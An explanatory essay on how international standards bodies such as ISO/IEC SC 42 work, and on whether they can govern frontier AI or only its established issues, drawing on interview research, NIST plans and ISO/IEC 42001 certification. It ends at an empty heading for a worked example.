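# Can International Standards Govern Advanced AI, or Only Its Established Issues?

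## What is an international standard, and how does it take effect?

An international standard is a document of rules or guidance that experts from many countries agree on by consensus in a recognised body. Some standards fix physical dimensions, such as those of a shipping container. Others describe how an organisation should manage a risk or protect its data. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it. Governments and companies have turned to standards for artificial intelligence, including frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI is hard to standardise because consensus takes years, the leading models change within months, and people still disagree about what a safe or fair model would be.

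The usual definition comes from ISO/IEC's Guide 2 (2004), a vocabulary they have since confirmed as current. It covers documents that set out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, provided that the authors reached consensus and a recognised body gave its approval. Under a note to the definition, which appears on the *Standard* page of HZN, the Croatian standards body, standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Under this definition, a safety test from an industry consortium is not a standard, however many firms run it. Some scholars use the word more widely, but Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi, two Oxford researchers who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, keep to the narrow sense in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* because the wider one covers too many kinds of document to analyse together.

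### The bodies

Standards bodies, also called standards development organisations (SDOs), produce standards through formal procedures. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most fields, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical technology. Each has one member per country. For example, the British Standards Institution is the United Kingdom's member of ISO and runs domestic "mirror committees" to settle the British position before delegates travel, as the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* explains. ISO and IEC write AI standards together in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42).

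The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency that organisations can join directly. Its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an independent global body that no government has formally authorised. In Europe, the regional counterparts of ISO and IEC are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes standards for the EU's AI Act.

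### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC now share one rulebook, the Directives, Part 1, by ISO/IEC (2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026. Suppose the British member wants SC 42 to write a new AI standard. It submits a proposal with at least an outline of the text, and the committee's participating members vote on it over 12 weeks, which the chair can cut to eight. Participating members are the countries that have promised to work and vote; other countries can observe. SC 42 has 48 participating members by the ITU's count. The proposal needs the support of two-thirds of those that vote, and in a committee of that size at least five of the countries in favour must also name experts to do the work.

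A working group then writes the draft. Countries nominate its experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity. Once they agree, the text goes to the national members as a committee draft for at least eight weeks of comment, and the committee has to respond to every comment. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that the members have reached consensus.

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, which need not be unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whose opposition is important enough to count. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but ISO/IEC say that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

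The enquiry ballot comes next. Every national member of ISO or IEC has 12 weeks to vote, whether or not it sits on the committee. To pass, the draft needs two-thirds of the votes from participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. If 40 participating members and 20 other countries vote, 27 of the 40 must approve, and 16 negative votes from any of the 60 will defeat the draft. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments, so a country with a moral or political objection must state it in technical terms. A final six-week ballot applies the same two requirements to the finished text, and nobody can make technical changes after that.

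At the default lengths, these four rounds of voting and comment take 38 weeks, not counting the time spent drafting and revising. The chair can shorten the process by skipping the committee draft, and a text that passes the enquiry ballot without technical changes goes straight to publication.

Roberts and Ziosi give the usual development time as 18, 24 or 36 months, which were separate tracks under the old rules. ISO (2026) announced in a circular to its members that a single limit would replace them. A project must now reach the approval stage within 36 months or be cancelled automatically, though an International Standard may get one extension of up to 12 months. This period starts only after the members accept the proposal, and the final ballot can come after it ends. Committees still set their own target dates, which can be much earlier.

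An outside organisation can also submit a finished document. The committee first votes for eight weeks on whether to recognise the organisation as a submitter, then for four weeks on whether to take up the document, which then goes to the ordinary 12-week enquiry ballot. Voting on a newcomer's first document therefore takes 24 weeks. That is quick for ISO, but a leading AI developer may well release a new model in that time.

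### Four kinds of document

Besides International Standards, ISO and IEC publish three other types of document, which committees use for subjects on which they have less agreement or less time.

| Document | When a committee uses it | May it set requirements? | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Members agree on a common solution | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
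| Technical Specification (TS) | The subject is still developing, or a draft standard failed to pass | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | The market needs something urgently | Yes | Simple majority of participating members voting |
| Technical Report (TR) | Members want to share information, such as a survey of current practice | No | Simple majority of participating members voting |

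Competing Technical Specifications can coexist, as can competing Publicly Available Specifications, but neither of these weaker forms may conflict with an existing International Standard. A Publicly Available Specification lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it or let it lapse. An International Standard has no fixed lifetime, but changing its technical content requires a new project and new ballots.

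The name "Technical Specification" is confusing because it reflects how firm the agreement was, not how detailed the text is. Detailed specifications in the ordinary sense, meaning granular requirements such as test methods or benchmarks, can appear in any document that sets requirements.

### Why firms adopt some standards and resist others

Why would a firm follow a voluntary document at all? That depends on the problem the document addresses. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal proposed a typology that much later work uses (Abbott and Snidal (2001), in *International 'standards' and international governance*). Building on it, Roberts and Ziosi list four problems:

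- *Technological interconnection*: products have to work together.
- *Transactions*: organisations want common contracts and procedures so that they can bargain more cheaply.
- *Physical externalities*: one actor's conduct directly harms or benefits others, as pollution does.
- *Policy externalities*: one country's laws impose costs on people and firms in another.

The list rests on a point from game theory. In the abstract of the working-paper version, Abbott and Snidal contrast coordination problems with Prisoners' Dilemmas. Two railway companies whose lines meet at a border face a coordination problem. Suppose each earns 10 if their tracks have the same gauge (the distance between the rails) and nothing if the gauges differ. Once both use the same gauge, neither can gain by switching, so the agreement holds without an inspector.

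Suppose two factories share a lake. A filter costs its owner 6 and gives each factory 4 in cleaner water. If both install filters, each gains 8 and pays 6, which leaves 2. If only one does, it loses 2 and its neighbour gains 4. Each factory is better off without a filter whatever the other does, so neither installs one and both end at 0, when they could have had 2. A standard describing an excellent filter does not change these payoffs. Someone has to change them, through a fine, a lost customer or a damaged reputation for a factory without a filter.

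Coordination can still go wrong. Two railways may each want their own gauge to become the standard, and the outcome can be arbitrary. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, an economic history of track gauge in Britain, continental Europe, North America and Australia, traces both the choice of gauge and the area it covered to chance events that later builders reinforced. Even so, the railways had their own reason to want a common gauge.

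Demand for interconnection standards in AI has been low because companies' models seldom need to work together, although some such standards exist for cloud services and for the use of AI in telecoms networks. Transaction standards are rarer still and are mainly licences that set terms for sharing open models and datasets. Most AI standards work aims to make AI safer or more ethical, or to set common rules that work across several countries' laws. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that few organisations adopt these standards. That is roughly what we would expect if, as with keeping a shared lake clean, much of the benefit of complying goes to others.

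### How a voluntary document gains force

The strongest pressure to follow a standard comes from law. A legislature or regulator can cite a standard to draw on its authors' expertise. Citation can make the standard compulsory or give firms an approved way to comply with the law. In the EU, for example, the Commission requests European standards, known as harmonised standards, and then cites them in the Official Journal. A firm that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business and favours this use of standards, accepts that a standard cannot extend a regulation or replace the role of governments (ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025)).

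Certification works through reputation. An auditor checks that a firm meets a standard, and the firm shows the certificate to customers. For instance, independent auditors can verify compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, a *management system standard* for how an organisation manages its AI work. It covers policies, duties and internal reviews, but not the performance of any particular model. Several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees worried that a certificate for a language model could lose its value soon after issue, because developers keep changing the model, and thought it might be better to certify the organisation instead.

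Contracts can also make standards binding, without any public authority. Buthe (2010) observes in *Standards for Global Markets* that large buyers, including government agencies, may refuse to order from suppliers that don't comply with a standard. In some industries, a few dominant buyers have changed the conduct of whole supply chains this way. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will happen as easily in AI. A handful of developers sell general-purpose models to customers in every sector, so no single buyer has much leverage, though a government that buys on a large scale might be an exception.

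Trade law also puts pressure on governments to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers technical rules that could obstruct imports. Under its Article 2.4, where relevant international standards exist or are about to be finished, members "shall use them" as a basis for their own technical regulations. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* makes an exception for standards that would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of fulfilling a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Roberts and Ziosi describe the article as encouragement. Its wording is firmer than that, but they are right that the exception is broad and that national rules diverge in practice. A WTO committee has also set six principles for deciding which standards count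 as international, including openness, transparency and consensus. This is one reason ISO and IEC protect their slow procedures, since documents produced faster and with less consensus could fail to qualify.

### Two distinctions

People who argue about whether standards bodies should deal with advanced AI often confuse how detailed a rule is with how far experts agree. A *higher-level rule* covers processes, roles or management and leaves test methods and numerical limits to other documents, while a detailed specification supplies them. Experts largely agree on what good practice is for an *established issue*, while the science or the values are still in dispute for an *unsettled issue*. Roberts and Ziosi call these "trailing-edge" and "leading-edge" issues. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories.

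| | Established issue | Unsettled issue |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher-level rule** | An organisation assigns duties for AI risk and reviews its own performance (ISO/IEC 42001) | A frontier developer publishes a policy on severe risks and chooses its own tests and limits |
| **Detailed specification** | Metrics and treatments for bias in systems that sort cases into categories (ISO/IEC TS 12791) | A benchmark that scores how safely a frontier model behaves |

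The placements are matters of degree. Researchers have studied bias in classification systems for years and have tested several remedies, yet SC 42 issued its document on the subject as a Technical Specification, which is used for subjects still under development. Bias in a chatbot's open-ended text would belong in the unsettled column, since experts have no comparable agreement on what a fair answer is or how to measure fairness.

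Roberts and Ziosi would have the standards bodies set higher-level rules on established issues, and newer and faster institutions write detailed specifications on unsettled ones. Their proposal is much less definite about who should write detailed specifications where experts already agree, or set higher-level rules where experts do not.

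## Why might standards bodies be suited only to established issues?

Earlier writers gave the standards bodies a much larger role than Roberts and Ziosi. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) feared that countries would compete for AI companies by relaxing their rules. He argued that international standards could help prevent this because there are already bodies to write them and laws, purchasing rules and trade agreements to spread them. He wanted standards to cover how leading laboratories conduct research as well as what they sell.

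Cihon sketched two such standards. The first, a safety process standard, would have researchers complete a checklist before starting a project, recording precisely what the system should do, how they will make it robust and how they will check it. Later versions could define high-risk projects and require outside certification, perhaps with real-time monitoring of large-scale computer use. The second would set a uniform way to measure AI systems' abilities, so that a future international agreement could refer to it. ISO's methods for measuring greenhouse gas emissions play a similar role for the Paris Agreement. Cihon added that a standard of this second kind "cannot come ahead of fundamental research".

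Laboratories would need to learn how standards work and join the national committees that contribute to SC 42. At the time, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee, and none were on the British one. A laboratory or consortium could also write its own document and later submit it to ISO, as Adobe did with the PDF format. Governments and large buyers could then require compliance with it.

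Cihon recognized that incentives would be a problem. Customers have less reason to ask about a practice the further it is from a sale, and he found no precedent for a standard that governs fundamental research. His most hopeful comparison was ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries by 2017, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. He acknowledged that it had not solved the larger environmental problems.

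O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call a few years later in a forum post, *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.) They described a path that safety rules often follow in the United States:

1. Experts in industry converge on good practice.
2. A private standards body turns some of that practice into standards.
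3. The government cites suitable standards in regulation.
4. ISO and similar bodies harmonise the standards across countries.

They worried that good safety practices for advanced AI would not become standards because no capable body would be ready to take them up. They wanted a new body if the existing ones proved inadequate, one that could start or update a standard very rapidly, publish it for free, and state how much it reduces the worst risks.

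Both proposals relied on standards moving faster than law. Cihon (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, called them an "agile tool". They are agile compared with legislation, but much less so compared with the release of new models. Another limit is that standards carry good practice from the leading developers to everyone else, which makes it "difficult for them to influence the vanguard", according to a comment on O'Keefe and colleagues' post. The commenter mentions "my initial report" and so is presumably Cihon.

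The underlying disagreement is about whether standards committees can produce agreement among experts or mostly only record it. Cihon thought that experts reach agreement in committees, and that committees would help settle which AI research is mature enough to standardise. If committees can mostly only record agreement reached elsewhere, taking up an unsettled issue will lead to delay or a vague text.

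### Fifty interviews about fairness

The best evidence on this comes from Roberts and Ziosi. They relied on 50 interviews with insiders because little public information exists on who proposes or drafts standards, and no public dataset shows who adopts them. The interviews were semi-structured, covering set topics but leaving room to follow up on answers. They asked about existing AI standards, whether these suit advanced AI, and whether standards bodies or other institutions should fill the gaps.

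The interviewees were deliberately chosen to represent different positions, a method called *maximum variation sampling*. Some wrote standards in the established bodies, some worked for competitors such as business consortia, and others used standards in government or companies. Standards writers know the procedures best but also have an interest in producing more standards. One interviewee said that to some of them, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

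The case was fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Fairness is a relatively mature subject in AI policy, but language models have made it harder to achieve. An older system that sorts job applicants does one task, so its developers can correct its training data, its training or its decisions. A language model learns from general text, supports many products and changes often, so bias is much harder to find and correct.

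Interviewees generally thought standards could help, and said the standards bodies had a strong reputation among governments and industry. They also described four obstacles: adoption, values, participation and speed.

Adoption of international AI standards is low, with exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, for which Anthropic and Infosys have announced certificates. One reason is weak incentives. Another is that industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, also publish guidance and benchmarks that overlap with formal standards. Interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice.

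Many doubted that committees could handle questions of value such as fairness, since members have to argue on technical grounds. Others thought a standard could help if it stayed abstract. For instance, the ISO/IEC report TR 24027 treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

Standards bodies have struggled to be both inclusive and fast. Civil society groups, small firms and poorer countries often lack the money and time for standards work. When the bodies tried to include more people, newcomers who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. ISO has quicker procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi consider them still slow compared with the pace of AI development. They also warn that less scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

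Roberts and Ziosi attribute views to "many" or "some" participants without giving counts, so their interviews are good evidence that these problems exist but weaker evidence of how serious each one is.

### The case for dividing the labour

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A standards body publishes an International Standard only after its members reach consensus, which usually takes years.
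2. On unsettled AI issues experts do not yet agree, and models and test methods change within those years.
3. A standard on such an issue will therefore fail, arrive out of date or lack the detail that developers need.
4. On established issues members can agree, and the bodies' reputation, certification schemes and links to regulators then encourage firms to comply.
5. Industry consortia and government institutes can write and revise detailed specifications much faster.
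6. Standards bodies should therefore set higher-level rules on established issues and rely on partners for detailed specifications on unsettled ones.

Roberts and Ziosi use "standards" only for the higher-level documents and call the detailed ones "specifications". Other writers use the word less carefully. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) complains that people agree that standards are important for frontier safety without making clear what they mean by the word.

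A single standard can give a shipping container's dimensions and the load it must bear, which is enough for a factory to build one and an inspector to test it. An AI standard might require a developer to evaluate a model before release, but someone still has to supply the test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, could do so and could replace a benchmark without waiting for ISO to revise the standard.

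Roberts and Ziosi call such a partner a *regulatory intermediary*, a term they take from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal. An intermediary does part of a regulator's work, such as explaining a rule to firms or checking that they comply. ISO already does this when a law cites one of its standards. Roberts and Ziosi would add another intermediary. A legislature might require developers to control harmful bias, a standards body would describe the process, and a consortium or safety institute would write the tests. This could give the partner a lot of power, because if complying with the law depends in practice on passing a consortium's test, the consortium can make the law stricter or more lenient by changing the test.

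One of two alternatives Roberts and Ziosi considered is that newer organisations could replace the standards bodies altogether, as happened with Internet standards. They think the comparison fails because Internet standards solved a coordination problem, whereas safety standards need outside pressure. Governments and certifiers can apply that pressure, and the older bodies already have ties to them.

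The older bodies could instead speed up, by using their quicker document types more often or reforming their procedures. Roberts and Ziosi answer that this would weaken the consensus that governments value these bodies for, and still leave them slower than a consortium. Dividing the labour avoids both problems. It also fits ISO's shift from leading-edge to trailing-edge issues, which they note has been under way since the 1990s.

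### Gaps in the argument

These premises give standards bodies a reason to avoid unsettled issues, but not to avoid detail. The bodies cannot handle detail that quickly goes out of date, but where experts agree on a method and the method changes slowly, a consensus procedure can produce a good detailed specification, as it did for containers.

Fairness may also be an unusual case, and Roberts and Ziosi say they did not choose it to represent every area. It combines rapid technical change with deep disagreement about values, while other frontier issues may have only one of these problems. Hardly anyone defends the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), so a standard on protecting them could struggle to keep up with the technology without provoking much dispute over values. The findings on adoption, participation and speed mostly concern how the bodies work, so they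 should apply to other subjects better than the findings on values do. A later paper, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), covers a broader case, comparing developers' policies on severe risks with international standards for risk management.

Interviewing a varied sample of people reduces the effect of their interests but does not remove it. People who work in standards bodies have reason to praise those bodies' reputation, and people in consortia have reason to call standards bodies slow. An ISO grant also helped pay for the research. The finding on speed is the easiest to trust because ISO's published deadlines support it. No comparable public record supports the findings on reputation and adoption.

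The advice that standards bodies stick to established issues is circular if an issue counts as established only after a standards body has agreed on it. A committee needs some way to tell beforehand whether an issue is established.

It's also unclear what to do about higher-level rules, such as process rules, on unsettled issues. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) that process rules are especially important where no metrics yet exist to support performance rules.

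Such a rule is useful only if a developer could break it. Suppose nobody can reliably measure how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A rule could still require the developer to write down, before testing, what result would stop the release, to name the person who decides, and to keep the records for an auditor. A careless developer would break that rule. A rule to take appropriate measures against unacceptable risks would be useless, because almost any conduct satisfies it. Even under the more specific rule, a developer could choose a very lax limit, follow the procedure perfectly and release a dangerous model. NIST accepts that organisations need more foundational work on how to set their risk tolerance.

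### Five tests of readiness

NIST sorted possible subjects for AI standards into three tiers of priority. It asked whether people recognise a clear need for a standard, whether international involvement would improve it, whether finishing it soon would make it more valuable, and whether a scientific foundation exists. The first three questions concern whether the standard is worth the effort, and the last concerns whether the subject is ready for one. NIST warned that a standard written ahead of the science could be counterproductive "or even technically incoherent". It answered all four questions by judgement, however, and called for more thinking on how to assess readiness rigorously.

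Five tests would make "established" easier to check:

1. *Agreed terms*: do experts in different organisations use the key words in the same sense?
2. *A repeatable measurement*: do independent teams that assess the same system get nearly the same result?
3. *Demonstrated practice*: have several organisations used the method in real work, with evidence that it helps?
4. *Tolerable disagreement on values*: can countries with different laws and ethics accept the same text, perhaps because it leaves the choice of limits to them?
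5. *Sufficient shelf life*: will the content stay useful for longer than the committee needs to write its replacement?

Because of ISO's procedures, the contents of a standard need to stay useful until a revision can replace them. Even if a committee starts revising a standard on the day of publication, the old text stays in place while members draft and vote. If this takes 36 months, and every new model easily passes the standard's benchmark after 18, firms would have a useless benchmark for half of every cycle. A rule about who may approve a model's release could stay useful for several cycles.

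A detailed specification should pass all five tests. A higher-level rule can do without an agreed technical measurement if two auditors who see the same records would agree on whether the firm complied. It also matters which test an issue fails, because more research may produce a repeatable measurement but won't resolve a disagreement between two countries about which kind of inequality matters most.

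Committees would do better to apply these tests to narrow questions than to whole subjects. NIST placed all four subjects in the table below in its top tier, as urgently needed and ready for standardisation, but found that parts of each were not ready.

| Subject | Ready or nearly ready in 2024, according to NIST | Needed more work |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | General methods, such as showing that a test measures what it should; testing for bias | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave); measuring how well safeguards work |
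| Origin of digital content | Recording a file's history in its metadata | Watermarks; detection of AI-made content |
| Information about systems and data | Documents that describe a model or dataset to its users | Ways for users to report problems back to developers |
| Risk management | Processes for managing risk across an organisation | How an organisation sets its risk tolerance |

NIST's confidence about bias testing seems to conflict with what the interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi. Both can be right, because experts might agree on how to run and report a bias test without agreeing on how much bias is acceptable or what bias means in a chatbot's answer. Lower on its list, NIST said that measuring AI's energy use needed more scientific work and that techniques for explaining AI decisions needed significant foundational work. Despite progress since then, a report published by NIST (2026)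 again lists terminology, testing and risk management as areas in urgent need of standards.

Someone has to apply the tests, and the people who propose a project have an incentive to call it ready. A committee could ask them to submit results from independent teams with the proposal. As another check, the reader who commented on O'Keefe and colleagues' post suggested surveying experts regularly on how mature each candidate practice is.

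### Agreement in stages

An issue that fails these tests now may pass them later, and some writers propose that industry prepare it for the standards bodies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes this for frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say how they will test for and respond to severe risks. These frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The thresholds are often vague. OpenAI's, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model had met that threshold.

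Pistillo would replace such thresholds with a common list of *precursory capabilities*, smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. The appearance of one of these skills gives a warning. Developers would first agree on a list in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. ISO and IEC, or national bodies, would then bring in governments and academics and turn the list into a formal standard, which developers' frameworks and future laws could cite.

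Pistillo considers the objections that scientists understand AI capabilities poorly, that experts may never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe, and that ISO's procedures are too slow for the frequent updates a list of those skills would need. He replies that experts can begin with the parts they agree on, and that a faster forum can do the early work. He cites the SERT standard for computer servers, which an industry consortium developed before ISO and IEC incorporated it into one of their own standards.

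That precedent is only partly reassuring. SERT rates energy efficiency, which engineers can measure repeatedly and which keeps its meaning when new servers come out. It is harder to establish that a dangerous ability requires a particular skill, and a new model might have the ability without that skill. Starting with the developers also has a drawback, since they would choose the categories before everyone else joined.

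Pistillo agrees with Roberts and Ziosi that quicker bodies should go first. But Pistillo wants the standards bodies to eventually take over the detailed list of skills, while Roberts and Ziosi would leave such details with the partners. One way to choose is by the list's shelf life. If the list stops changing much from one generation of models to the next, ISO could adopt it. If not, it should stay with an organisation that can revise it quickly.

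*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains a similar plan for experiments that test AI using random assignment. Its guidelines are voluntary for now, but as the field matures, institutions could make some of them formal requirements, such as registering an experiment's design before running it. The plan's model is the TOP Guidelines on openness in research, which a committee proposed in 2015. They have done well for a voluntary code, with thousands of journals and organisations adopting them, but a substantially updated version did not follow until 2025.

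### Standardising the format first

Committees might not need to wait for agreement on the hardest questions if they standardise only how developers report their answers. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for "ISO-like interoperability protocols" under which each AI system would carry a machine-readable file with fixed fields for its purpose, data sources, bias, energy use, known limitations and status under relevant laws. Their sample file, for a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first, records that the tool is not validated for children. Regulators in different countries could read the same file and apply their own limits.

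Wasi and colleagues point to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which spread through a US executive order and government purchasing requirements, without a treaty. They also cite the pairing of EU data protection law with ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. They admit that AI is harder, because ISO 27001 covers an organisation's processes, while the file they propose would have to describe how an AI model behaves, which can change with new prompts.

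They answer the objection that standards lag behind innovation by arguing that a standard can have a stable core and modules that change faster. An international body would release major versions every few years, and specialists could update the modules for their own fields in between. Like Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour, this separates content by how long it stays current, but it keeps all of it within one family of standards.

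A common format would show where developers measure things differently, but it wouldn't make their results comparable. Developers would have to say which fairness metric they used and why, but readers still couldn't compare scores based on different metrics. The proposal also requires developers to report energy use under a standardised test, although NIST found in 2024 that methods for measuring it still needed foundational work. As Wasi and colleagues acknowledge, a cryptographic signature can show that nobody altered a number after signing, but auditors would have to rerun the evaluation to find out whether the developer had picked a flattering test set. A standards body could therefore begin with fields that are easy to define and check, such as a system's name, version and intended use, and add scores for bias or energy once the measurements behind them are repeatable.

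## What has already been standardised in AI?

SC 42 had published 40 documents by September 2025 and was working on 61 more, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). ISO's page for the committee listed only six published documents in December 2020, and three years later the committee's chair, Diab (2023), counted 20 in *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*. An undated sales catalogue, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists 45.

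Many of these documents contain no rules. Of the eight that SC 42 published in the year before its 2025 plan, four were International Standards, two were Technical Specifications and two were Technical Reports. The Technical Reports give companies information but set no requirements for them to meet. One describes the benefits that people see in AI systems, and the other surveys AI's environmental effects.

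We can work out how long some projects took from the meeting records of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee. Each starting date below is the date of the meeting at which SC 42 approved the project or agreed to put it to a ballot.

| Document | Subject | Start | Publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in an organisation | October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 |
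| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Bias in classification and regression | October 2021 | October 2024 | 36 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing an AI system's impact | April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Rules for auditors who certify against 42001 | Autumn 2022 | July 2025 | About 32 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explaining AI systems' behaviour | October 2020 | September 2025 | 59 |

Explainability took by far the longest, which fits NIST's view that the subject still needed foundational work. ISO would probably have cancelled the project under the 36-month limit it has since introduced. SC 42 began work on 42001 two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and finished it a year afterwards.

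### Terms, risks, impacts and data

SC 42 uses ISO/IEC 22989 as the dictionary for its other documents. ISO/IEC (2022) also intend it to help developers, customers and regulators understand one another. The standard includes a scale of automation, which Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) use in *AI Agents Under EU Law* to describe AI agents. These are systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. They equate a fully autonomous agent with the scale's fifth level, and dismiss as science fiction a system that could change its own goals without oversight. The scale describes how much an agent does without human help but not how much damage it could do, so an agent that searches a library and one that pays invoices could both be at level five.

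ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, by adding sources of risk that are common in AI, such as poor training data. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. The organisation then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, compares the results with its limits, chooses a response and monitors for changes. Because the document contains only guidance, organisations cannot be certified against it.

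ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessment, which starts from the people a system affects. If a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, its risk assessment might concentrate on bad loans and fines, while an impact assessment would also cover the effects on applicants who are wrongly refused and cannot find out why. The document gives organisations guidance on identifying and recording such effects, including those from foreseeable uses that the developer did not plan.

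The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality is more technical. Its first five parts cover terminology, measures, management requirements, processes and oversight by senior managers. Part 2, on measures, builds on older data standards and covers text, images and audio as well as tables.

Completeness is one such measure. If 400 of the bank's 10,000 past loans have no recorded outcome, 96% of the records are complete in that respect, and any competent team should get the same figure. Completeness is harder to define for a trillion words of web text used to train a language model. A team can still count duplicates or missing labels, but nobody has a list of everything the text should contain.

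### Testing

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. Part 2, a Technical Specification (ISO/IEC, 2025), applies the established software testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 to AI. Testers first identify a system's risks and then choose techniques to match. Part 3 covers verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and suits its intended purpose. Its methods include mathematical proof and simulation.

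Both parts cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. This is a small working case of the partnership that Roberts and Ziosi recommend. ISO lists MLCommons as an official liaison of SC 42, with access to the committee's documents. But a developer can follow either document without running the benchmarks, and neither part requires a particular score before a model is released.

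Much of the series is unfinished. In 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's plan for the next three years included a part on machine learning systems that stop learning before release. The plan placed a part on systems that keep learning after release five or more years away. Singapore has since proposed a part on testing generative AI (EnterpriseSG, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

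### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001 is the document that companies advertise, because an outside auditor can certify them against it. It has the same basic structure as ISO's other management system standards, so a company that already manages information security under ISO 27001 can reuse many of its procedures. The main steps are:

1. *Scope.* The organisation decides which of its activities and AI systems the management system covers, taking into account its role (for example, developer or user) and what regulators and customers expect.
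2. *Policy.* Senior managers adopt an AI policy, commit to meeting the requirements that apply to them, and assign responsibilities.
3. *Risk assessment.* The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and ranks the risks. It must also assess what a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals and society.
4. *Controls.* It chooses how to treat each risk and compares its choices with a list of 38 controls in an annex. It records which controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others. Designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.
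5. *Operation.* It carries out the plan, keeps records, and repeats the assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes.
6. *Internal audit.* Impartial auditors chosen by the organisation check whether it follows both the standard and its own rules.
7. *Management review.* Senior managers consider the audit results and other evidence, and decide what to improve. If the organisation has broken a requirement, it must correct the problem and deal with the cause.

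The controls are short. One requires the organisation to define and document measures for verifying and validating an AI system, and to specify criteria for using them, but it does not name a test or a passing score. A separate annex explains how to implement the controls, and SC 42 is preparing a longer guide, ISO/IEC 42003. MLCommons is contributing to that guide and wants it to treat benchmarks as a source of continuous feedback during development and use, unlike traditional testing, which comes at the end.

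### What an auditor checks

An organisation can follow 42001 without a certificate. If it wants one, it hires a certification body, ideally one that a national accreditation body has found competent. The auditors first read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. They then interview staff and examine records to see whether people do what the documents require. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year.

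ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including the specialised knowledge auditors need. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the first audits of AI companies took place without a published international standard for them.

Suppose a company requires its head of safety to approve every release. An auditor might select several releases and ask for the impact assessment, the test results and the signed approval for each. A missing signature would be a *nonconformity*, which the company has to correct. A company that doesn't fix a serious nonconformity can lose its certificate.

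An audit can miss problems because it checks only a sample of releases. If a company made 12 releases in a year, one of them without approval, an auditor who picked three at random would have a 25% chance of picking the unapproved one. An experienced auditor would do better by choosing the riskiest releases, but the audit would still miss a model released a week later.

A certificate is therefore evidence that an organisation had a working system for managing AI when the auditors visited. It isn't evidence that any model passed a safety test, since auditors don't have to run the models. It also may not cover the whole company. A developer could certify the division that sells a chatbot and leave out the one that trains new models, so a customer needs to read the scope printed on the certificate. The customer would also learn a lot from the list of controls the company left out, but companies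 don't have to publish it.

Certificates for AI products may follow. SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment (checking that requirements are met) have a joint group working on schemes for AI systems. SC 42 says that 42006 can form part of a scheme for certifying AI products or services. Such a scheme would still need requirements to check products against, which 42001 does not supply.

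### A worked example: dangerous biological help

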